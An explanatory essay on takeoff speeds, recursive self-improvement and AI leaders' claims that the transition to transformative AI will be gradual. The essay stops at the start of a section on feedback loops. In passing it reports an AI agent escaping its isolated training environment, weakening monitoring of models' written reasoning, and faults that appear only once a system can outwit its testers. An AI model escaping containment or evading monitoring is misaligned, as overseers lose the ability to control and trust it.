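# Would a gradual transition to transformative AI leave human life recognisable?

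## What gradual, abrupt and recognisable mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Leaders of several large companies trying to build it often tell the public that the change will be gradual and that ordinary life will continue through it, as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued in several essays. Some of the disagreement over this claim is about facts concerning AI and the economy, but much of it comes from the words, because "gradual" has at least four meanings in this debate and "recognisable" depends on which part of life is meant.

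### The basic terms

Holden Karnofsky of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy introduced the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in 2016. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers misunderstand the definition. The threshold is far higher than the everyday use of "transformative" suggests. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses AI's effects on business and the spread of surveillance, and places them all well short of that threshold.

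*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives another definition alongside Karnofsky's: machines that can, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than humans. This definition is based on AI's abilities, whereas Karnofsky's is based on its effects on the world. Such machines could go unused because of their cost or the law, and far less capable AI might still remake the economy.

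Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work at human level, though definitions of that level differ. OpenAI describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a lower threshold, the performance of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, reviews eight competing definitions of AGI and closely related terms. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition. The RAND report cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median predicted date for machines able to outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the one for the full automation of labour.

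Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which it would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Researchers define its start and end differently. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%.

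Many accounts of a short takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a possible route from AGI to superintelligence, and notes that it has been compared to a "singularity", after which technology changes so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that writers use the term RSI inconsistently. The loosest sense covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology humans have had, while the strictest requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds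 up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed. AI could do all AI research without producing such an acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

### Four senses of gradual

People who call the path to transformative AI gradual may mean that AI progress will stay on trend, that the transition will take a long time, that companies will release the technology in steps, or that people will not experience the change as sudden. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

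*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the usual definition of a discontinuity as a particular advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past data. The size of the jump is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. Computer chess had a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Progress without such jumps is continuous, however steep the trend.

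Suppose a capability doubles every four months. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications, its growth is a straight line. The capability is eight times as great after one year and 512 times as great after three, without departing from the trend.

Real trends are in this range. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. At the seven-month rate, it would grow about 35-fold in three years. Genewein and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three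 years.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of past progress, so a jump of a given number of years is larger when the trend is steeper. On a trend that rises eightfold a year, a laboratory that overnight produced a system eight times better than its last would have jumped only one year ahead. A ten-year jump, around the size at which AI Impacts finds discontinuities to be rare, would be about a billionfold improvement.

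Recursive self-improvement is also hard to classify under this definition. If AI speeds up AI research, each step comes a little sooner than the one before, and progress accelerates without a sudden jump. AI Impacts grants that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though with fast enough growth it would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". If the four-month doubling time shrank to two months, the capability would grow 64-fold in a year instead of eightfold. It would then be a year ahead of the old trend, with no single advance responsible. AI Impacts leaves it to judgement how to draw the trend, so two careful people could disagree about whether this progress had been continuous.

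**Slow in calendar time.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A 512-fold improvement over three years would be moderate on his scale, though most people would not consider three years a long time.

Readers still often take "continuous" to mean "slow". *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this a common misinterpretation. It adds that being able to predict a change does not make it safe if the predicted change is an upheaval. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, withdraws the label "slow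 takeoff" for a similar reason. Davidson's forecast had AI going from 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, a terrifying descent on an unbroken slope.

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger AI systems so that society can adjust to each before the next. OpenAI has argued for this approach, saying that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. A company can choose this policy, but no single company controls how research advances AI capability.

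The size of each step depends on how long the company waits between releases. If capability doubles every four months, a company that releases three times a year gives the public one doubling at a time. A company that holds back for two years releases a 64-fold improvement at once, even if its own researchers saw smooth progress. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it enters widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Careful release affects when the public gets a product, but does not by itself slow the research behind it. In the same statement, OpenAI expected that a transition which started slowly would still happen "pretty quickly in the final stages".

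"Gradual" can also mean that people feel the change as smooth, which a smooth trend does not guarantee. If 2% of a country's workers lost their trade to AI every year, the national statistics would show a gentle slope, but each of those workers would still experience an abrupt change. A large change can also feel smooth. An office may pass its decisions to software one at a time, with no change large enough for anyone to object to, and end up with an arrangement its staff would never have agreed to in a single move. Whether a transition feels gradual therefore depends partly on whose experience counts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be a better picture than one great step at the arrival of AGI. Whether people would feel such a series as gradual depends on how much time they had between changes.

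### How fast a slow takeoff is

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed defining slow takeoff by economic growth rather than calendar time. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes his definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and over an eight-year period that ends before the first two-year doubling begins.

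Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | about 3%, close to the recent norm |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's "slow" takeoff begins with growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and growth then becomes several times faster still. Taken alone, his condition on doubling times would allow output to double over four years and double again in the fifth. The world would then produce four times as much as it had five years earlier, a rise that takes about 47 years at 3% annual growth. This takeoff is slow only compared with the alternative, in which the economy looks fairly ordinary until shortly before output doubles within a single year.

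The definition does limit how sharply growth may speed up. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both long before the Industrial Revolution, which therefore counts as a slow takeoff. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in four thousand years or less. The other falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC and seems to coincide with the start of farming, but it is less certain because the records are so sparse.

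Economic output can also be a late and misleading sign of what AI is doing. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and points out that the AI part may hardly show in the total until it is about to dominate. Suppose, for illustration, that AI produces 0.001% of world output and that its part grows eightfold a year, the same four-month doubling as before, while the rest grows at 3%. Total growth stays below 4% for three years, then reaches 6% in the fourth year, 27% in the fifth and 157% in the sixth. Output has then more than doubled within a year without an earlier four-year doubling, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet AI's own part never left its trend, so a path can be on trend without being a slow takeoff. The example assumes that AI's part can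 keep multiplying without being held back by the rest of the economy, and much of the argument among economists is about that assumption.

### Four levels at which life can stay recognisable

Genewein and colleagues list the areas that AGI could alter: the economy, work, education, science, politics, social interaction and culture. They also allow that AI may matter no more than the internet or smartphones did. In the wide range between those outcomes, some parts of life change past recognition and others hardly at all. It helps to look at four levels separately, each with a sign an observer could check.

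| Level | What it covers | A sign that it remains recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal life | Family, friendship, home | Most children grow up in a household with human relatives who look after them |
| Use of time | How people fill their waking hours | Most adults of working age spend much of the week on work or study |
| Institutions | Employment, schools, courts, government | Most adults live by wages, their own or those of someone in their household |
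| Human control | Who sets society's direction | Voters or officials can overturn an important decision by an AI system, and the reversal takes effect |

These signs are crude, since pensioners do not live on wages now and many people in poorer countries never have. Still, a large change in any of them would be hard to dismiss, and anyone who says life will go on much as before should be willing to name the signs they expect to stay roughly the same.

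Whether human life stays recognisable depends on which part of it is judged. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* surveys policies for sharing income during the transition to an economy in which AI carries out all essential production, research and decision-making. If those policies worked, a family at the end of the transition might have the same house, the same friends and more money than before. Their home life would be recognisable, but employment and control would not, because nobody in the family would earn a wage and no human would make the essential decisions.

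Daily life could also become strange to us while citizens kept as much control over their government as before. For example, a country might vote to cut the working week to ten hours because machines had made it rich enough.

Control is the hardest level to observe, because elections and parliaments can continue after they have stopped deciding much. It is also unclear whose control is meant. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI surveillance could irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, even if AI never has an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In such a country, humans would still rule and most people would go to work and come home as usual, but they would have no way left to change who governed them.

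## What AI leaders mean by a gradual transition

Since 2023 the heads of the large AI companies have used "gradual" in different senses when describing the pace of the transition, and OpenAI's sense has changed over time. The company first recommended a gradual transition. In 2025 Altman went further and predicted one, and by late 2026 he was asking for limits on how capable AI may become. He and his colleagues also predicted enormous change throughout.

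### OpenAI's case for small steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI "is better than a sudden one". It wanted to give society time to adapt and to avoid a situation in which people have only one chance to get things right. If companies released weaker systems first, people could learn what those systems do while mistakes still did little harm, and could work out what they wanted from the technology by using it.

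In the same document, however, OpenAI thought progress might continue past the first AGI, possibly at the pace of the previous decade and for a long time, in which case the world could become "extremely different from how it is today". It added that AI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly fast. OpenAI therefore thought AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced of them might one day agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. It also said it would rethink its policy of releasing systems in steps if the harms of release, including an unsafe race between developers, began to outweigh the benefits.

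By early 2025 OpenAI had tied this preference to a view of how AI develops. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it said it used to expect a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The only way to prepare for such a moment was to treat each existing system with more caution than it seemed to need, which is why OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that releasing systems helps safety because the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how the current one is used.

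"Continuous" in this argument means only that no single step decides everything. OpenAI still expected AGI's transformative effects to start within a few years, and thought the world afterwards would probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. Five centuries ago, most people farmed, far fewer worked for wages, and hardly anyone could vote a government out of office, but parents brought up their children as they do now. An even larger change could replace nearly every institution around personal life and still leave personal life recognisable.

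### A smooth curve with steep effects

Altman set out the economics behind his view in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay. The first is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. The second is that the price of using AI of a given ability falls about tenfold every year. The third is that each equal step in intelligence multiplies its social and economic value by more than the last step did, so the value grows faster than exponentially.

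Together these allow steady progress to have explosive results. Suppose that AI companies use ten times more resources each year, so that intelligence rises by one unit a year. If the first unit triples the value of AI, the second multiplies it by four, the third by five and so on, then AI is worth 60 times as much after three years and 2,520 times as much after five. (These multipliers are invented for illustration, since Altman gave none.) A chart of intelligence over time would still be a straight line. Altman also compared the fall in AI's price with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months. Over three years, that doubling produces a fourfold gain, while a tenfold yearly fall in price produces a thousandfold gain.

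He wrote in this essay that the world "will not change all at once; it never does", and that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024. But in the long run he expected huge changes to society and the economy, with jobs that might look little like today's. He also worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". As one remedy, he was willing to consider a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

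Altman returned to the shape of the curve in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), where he announced that the takeoff had started and described technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. Any exponential curve has this property. If a capability doubles every four months, it is now eight times its level a year ago, and in a year it will be eight times its present level. The gain over the next year will therefore be eight times the gain over the past year, and the same will be true a year later. The past will always look flat by comparison, regardless of how much disruption the next year brings.

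In the same essay Altman described how progress might speed up. If AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month (a 120-fold acceleration), the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". He called the existing use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and imagined a second loop in which robots run the mines, factories and chip plants that produce more robots. All this fits on one smooth curve only if the curve can bend upwards sharply. As the previous section explained, AI Impacts leaves it to judgement how to draw a trend, and Altman drew one that allows such a bend.

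### What Altman expects to stay the same

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families, do creative work, play games and swim in lakes, so "in the most important ways" the decade might not be wildly different. In other very important ways, he thought it would likely be wildly different from any earlier time. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, and society would become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. It probably would not adopt a new social contract all at once, but small changes would add up to a big one over a few decades. He also expected personal life to change for some people, who would connect their brains to computers, while many others went on living much as before.

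The transition Altman described is therefore gentle mostly in people's personal lives. He expected large changes in employment and in how people spend their time. He gave conditions for human control instead of a forecast. Developers would first have to solve the alignment problem, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country held too much of it.

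Sam Altman expected people to cope because they had coped before. He suggested that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs fake, yet the people who do them find them worthwhile. He gave a more recent example in October 2025 on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to the firm's transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he recalled that when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to pass for a person, people were shocked for a week or two and then carried on. He said AGI would also go "whooshing by" and turn out "more continuous than we thought". He agreed when his host Ben Horowitz remarked that it would not be the singularity, but he expected some strange or frightening moments, and some "really bad stuff", along the way.

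OpenAI used the same example a month later in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It forecast that despite rapid progress over the next few years "day-to-day life will still feel surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia even when they have much better tools. It also said that work will be different, that the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways, and that "the fundamental socioeconomic contract" may have to change. It estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about fortyfold a year, four times the factor in Altman's February essay.

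The Turing test is weak support for this forecast. A machine that converses well cannot necessarily do a job, so employers had little reason to reorganise their firms when computers passed the test, but they would have a strong reason if AI could do most intellectual work. OpenAI also observed that the gap between how most people used AI and what it could already do was "immense". If daily life had changed little partly because people were not yet using much of what AI could do, it could change more as they learned to use it, even if AI stopped improving.

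OpenAI did not commit itself on speed either. It described two schools of thought. According to the first, AI is a "normal technology" that will progress like earlier technological revolutions, from the printing press to the internet, and society will have a chance to adapt using the usual policy tools. According to the second, superintelligence will develop and spread faster than anything humanity has seen, typical regulation will not be able to do much, and the companies will have to work closely with several governments. OpenAI's forecast that daily life will stay constant fits the first view much better.

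Altman combined the two kinds of prediction again in *Ten years* (OpenAI, 2025), a December essay for the company's anniversary. He thought OpenAI was almost certain to build superintelligence within another ten years. The future would feel weird, he wrote, but "in some sense" daily life and the things people care most about would change very little. His February forecast of an unchanged routine had covered the short run, and 2025 in particular, but this version covered a decade that he expected to end with superintelligence.

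Altman soon suggested that this might come much earlier. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, he said that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years, according to *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

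### Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees with Altman that AI is improving smoothly but is far less reassuring about what that means. In a passage of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the public swings every few months between declaring AI stuck and hailing a breakthrough, while underneath there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Amodei (2026) opened the same essay by calling what is coming a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and said it was deeply unclear whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive.

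Amodei expects turbulence because he thinks smooth progress is leading to "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that last days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even a million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work in a year as ten million people. He thought such a system might be only one or two years away, but that it could take considerably longer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his longer-range forecast that if the exponential trend continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

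Responding to the smoothness claim, Lockwood says that the trend is jagged close up and smooth only from a distance, and that people have reinterpreted it so that it still seems to hold, as they did with Moore's law. This is a fair warning about all such claims, because someone who can choose afterwards which measure counts can make almost any history look continuous.

Amodei's later 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is mostly about institutions. He wrote that AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter in the several years that the US Congress can take to act. He saw a decent chance of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and wanted policy to slow the losses. Governments could insure workers against falls in their wages or give tax incentives to employers who keep their staff. If demand for labour fell permanently,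 a large part of the workforce would need long-term income support. He was still optimistic that people could live with deep purpose in a world where AI did everything better, just as people still devote their lives to chess.

This is close to Altman's view that private life would survive but the economy would not survive in its present form. The two men differed more over institutions. In 2025 Altman relied on society's ability to adapt quickly, whereas Amodei thought political institutions were too slow to adapt without a deliberate push. Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block the release of any that fail, modelled on aviation safety.

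Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that the change from AI could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. If that revolution took about a century, the AI transition would take about a decade. Bostrom would have called this a moderate or slow takeoff, but people would live through several generations' worth of upheaval in a single career. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace than he was predicting would be good for society, though slowing down would need coordination.

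Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is the clearest example of a leader who expected the transition to be slow as well as smooth. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he said that AGI would not be an event. Researchers would have to work out separately how machines can learn about the world from video, remember, reason and plan, which he thought would take at least a decade and probably much longer. His prediction that there would be no single event has held up better than his timing. By September 2026, AI systems were operating computers and carrying out research projects, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and no single invention had marked the transition.

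### From reassurance to limits

In June 2026 OpenAI was still comparing AI with electricity, which spread slowly. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki described electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. It did not transform every household overnight, but as access spread, it lengthened the usable day and took over some of the hardest housework. The comparison covers both diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and the technology's effects on personal life and the use of time.

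The same plan also described a much faster process. Altman and Pachocki believed that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress, and that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This differs from electricity, which did not design better generators. They also wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous", and that people should keep the job of deciding what is worth doing. They proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed so that society and safety research could keep up.

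Pachocki was more alarmed three months later in *An Alien Mind* (2026). If development continued on its current path, he expected the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", with AI increasingly driving its own development. Jumps of equal size at equal intervals would keep progress on trend, so they need not be discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense. He worried that nobody was prepared even for capabilities to keep rising rapidly.

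Much of his argument was about human control. OpenAI checked its models' motives mainly by reading the reasoning they wrote out before answering. He reported that the company could rely on this method less and less. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also feared that a few people with a large computer could do what had once taken thousands of experts.

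At that point, people still set the research priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, according to an accompanying OpenAI post quoted by Fortune (2026). More than half of the tasks that AI agents completed successfully in four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. But agents had already taken over much of the troubleshooting that some teams used to hold office hours for.

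In November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) recommended that developers measure how fast models are advancing by comparing their perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. A model that assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next has a perplexity of (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Pachocki hoped the measure would give the industry a scientific basis for pacing development. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

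A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They gave human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) sets out the proposal's two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Perplexity alone cannot determine where the first threshold should be, because it ranks models against one another and someone would still have to decide which score puts a model too far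 ahead of people.

Altman returned to the a16z podcast on 6 December 2026 and said that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He said he did not have high confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wanted shared limits on how fast and how far it may go. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, adds that Altman found this conclusion difficult as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He did not think the limits had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too.

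The terms Altman uses are a poor guide to how his views have changed. In June 2025 he said humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. In October 2025 he agreed that there would be no singularity, and in December 2026 he said one was about to begin. His requests to governments and rivals changed more clearly. In October 2025 he thought most regulation probably had a lot of downside, and he wanted careful safety tests only for extremely superhuman models. By December 2026 he wanted to restrict the process that would produce such models.

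He also sounded less sure about ordinary life. OpenAI had expected day-to-day life to feel surprisingly constant, but in the December interview he asked aloud what it would be like now that AI could make discoveries so quickly. He remained optimistic. He roughly expected AI to make things so cheap that measured economic output might even fall while the quality of life rose a great deal, and he thought that within a few decades people would hardly believe how bad life had been in 2026. He also thought the common cold would disappear.

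| Speaker | Expected pace | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | One smooth, steepening curve, already in takeoff | Family, creativity, games | Whole classes of jobs and, over decades, the social contract |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Rapid progress in AI, slow change in habits | The feel of day-to-day life | Work, and possibly the socioeconomic contract |
| Amodei, 2026 | Exponential, with powerful AI perhaps a year or two away | A sense of purpose, if society works at it | Employment and the balance of power between state and citizen |
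| Pachocki, September 2026 | More jumps at least as large as past ones, unless developers slow down | Human control, if people act to preserve it | AI could do most tasks |
| Altman, December 2026 | The eve of the singularity, with limits needed on self-improvement | People in control, if the limits work | Scientific discovery, medicine and prices |

### Objections to the reassurance

In a reply to OpenAI's safety page, a MIRI author objected that people confuse "continuous" with "slow". The confusion matters most for iterative deployment, because learning from one system before building the next takes time. Suppose capability doubles every four months, and a government needs two years to see what harm a system does, pass a law and enforce it. The law would come too late, even though capability grew in small steps, because the newest systems would by then be 64 times as capable as the one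 it was written for.

Iterative deployment also depends on lessons from one system applying to the next. OpenAI conceded on its safety page that what it learns from earlier models is useful but not definitive for later ones. Pachocki's explanation in *An Alien Mind* is that as models become more capable, they meet situations less and less like those in their training, and developers cannot be sure how they will act there. Iterative deployment is good at revealing faults that weaker systems already have, such as a tendency to flatter users, but much less reliable at revealing faults that appear only when a system can outwit its testers. Developers would have even less to learn from if progress came in one leap, so OpenAI is right that a continuous path is safer than a discontinuous one with the same destination and the same dates.

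Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticised the forecast that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He pointed out that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families, and they presumably swam in lakes too. Both have continued through the rise and fall of empires, several new religions and the Industrial Revolution, and they would probably continue in almost any future in which humans survive. The forecast therefore gives people very little help in telling a mild transition from a radical one.

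Altman's prediction would be wrong if AI killed everyone, or if most people gave up human company for machines. Many people would also agree with him that family and friendship matter most, and would accept a great deal of change elsewhere to keep them. But the prediction doesn't address worries about losing a job, or about living under a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or consent. Elsewhere in the same essay, Altman says that many jobs will go.

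OpenAI's November 2025 forecast is easier to test because it was about how daily life would feel over the next few years, and time-use surveys could show it to be wrong. But people who adapt quickly may report that life feels constant after it has changed a great deal, as in the example of the office that hands over its decisions one at a time. Altman relied on this adaptability when he wrote that wonders "become routine".

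### Gradual as a recommendation

A defender of OpenAI can reply that much of this criticism mistakes a recommendation for a prediction. The company said in 2023 that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one. Rapid progress does not refute that advice, and may make it more urgent. On this reading, the calls for limits in 2026 are consistent with OpenAI's earlier position, because it wrote in 2023 that coordination to slow down would probably be important. It repeated the idea in *Our principles*, where it expected periods in which developers and governments would have to solve serious safety or social problems before going further. Hassabis was likewise stating a preference when he wished for a slower pace than the one he predicted.

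This is a good defence of *Planning for AGI and beyond* and of much that Pachocki wrote, but a weaker one of Altman's 2025 essays. "One smooth curve" is a description, and "day-to-day life will still feel surprisingly constant" is a forecast, which OpenAI introduced with "we expect". Readers who took comfort from these sentences did not misread them, although many may have missed the warnings nearby.

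For years, OpenAI's main method of making the transition gradual was iterative deployment. In *Ten years*, Altman still called it one of the company's best decisions. He credited the release of ChatGPT with making people take AGI seriously, and observed that society had absorbed the technology at an unprecedented scale and speed. A policy meant to give the world time had thus helped produce this rapid adoption. Early release helped people see what was coming, but it also attracted customers and rivals who wanted the next system sooner.

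The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 are different because they would apply to what companies build, not only to what they release. The hard part is getting rivals to agree, since a company can sincerely prefer a slower transition and still help to speed it up. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he did not think a great acceleration of AI research was the right collective choice.

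All these speakers have money and influence at stake. The Washington Times (2025) pointed out Altman's large financial incentive when it reported on *The Gentle Singularity*. Investors like to hear that the technology will be immensely powerful, while voters and regulators may prefer to hear that it will arrive gently, so an essay that promises both suits a company that needs all three groups. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI argued that almost all uses of AI at current capability levels should face minimal additional regulation, and that the United States should avoid a patchwork of 50 state laws. A forecast that daily life will stay constant supports that argument. Warnings can also help a company if they lead to rules that established firms can afford and newcomers cannot. Amodei has rejected the idea that AI merely needs better marketing, and says people worry because they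 correctly see that the risks are real.

This is a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, though it does not show that any forecast is false. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores although competitors could use them to see where the company stood. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The proposal for industry-wide limits is weaker evidence of this kind, because limits that bind every laboratory would disadvantage OpenAI less than pausing alone.

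## Models of whether AI progress would accelerate itself

Altman's steepening curve and his later call for limits both depend on recursive self-improvement. People have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly by analogy with evolution, nuclear reactors and economic history. In September 2026, a group of economists set out a condition under which accelerating AI progress would sustain itself, and tried to estimate how close AI companies are to meeting it.

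### Explosion or broad growth

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument that AI progress would accelerate itself. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

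An intelligence explosion does not follow from Good's premises, because a machine that can improve its own design might make a smaller improvement each time. If the first redesign added 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20 points.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, argued that the gains would not shrink like this. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said that evolution had improved animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, but better brains did not make evolution itself more effective. If an AI redesigned itself, he argued, each gain would also improve the designer. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer made little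 difference until the average fission caused slightly more than one further fission. When that average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought an AI project might cross a similar threshold with an equally ordinary step, and leave the rest of the world behind in weeks or even hours.

Hanson doubted that any one project could pull so far ahead. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many organisations, which trade with and copy one another. A laboratory with a slightly better AI designer would still depend on what everyone else knew. But extrapolating from the way farming and then industry had sped up growth, Hanson thought machines that replaced human labour might make the world economy double in weeks. He expected this growth to be spread across the economy instead of concentrated in one laboratory.

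Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that has already changed the world a great deal. Yudkowsky had pointed to the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change to the brain led to civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so a large gain could go unrealised for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities and compete to sell them. He allowed for exceptions, such as a design that barely works until someone finds the one missing piece.

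This is a good reason to expect warning signs, but there may not be time to act on them. If capability doubles every four months, the system half as capable as the newest one is only four months old. A company may also keep the slightly worse system to itself.

### The two feedback loops

The central disagreement is over how much a better AI speeds up the next improvement, and none of the four could estimate this effect reliably. Cunningham and colleagues split it into parts that researchers could measure.

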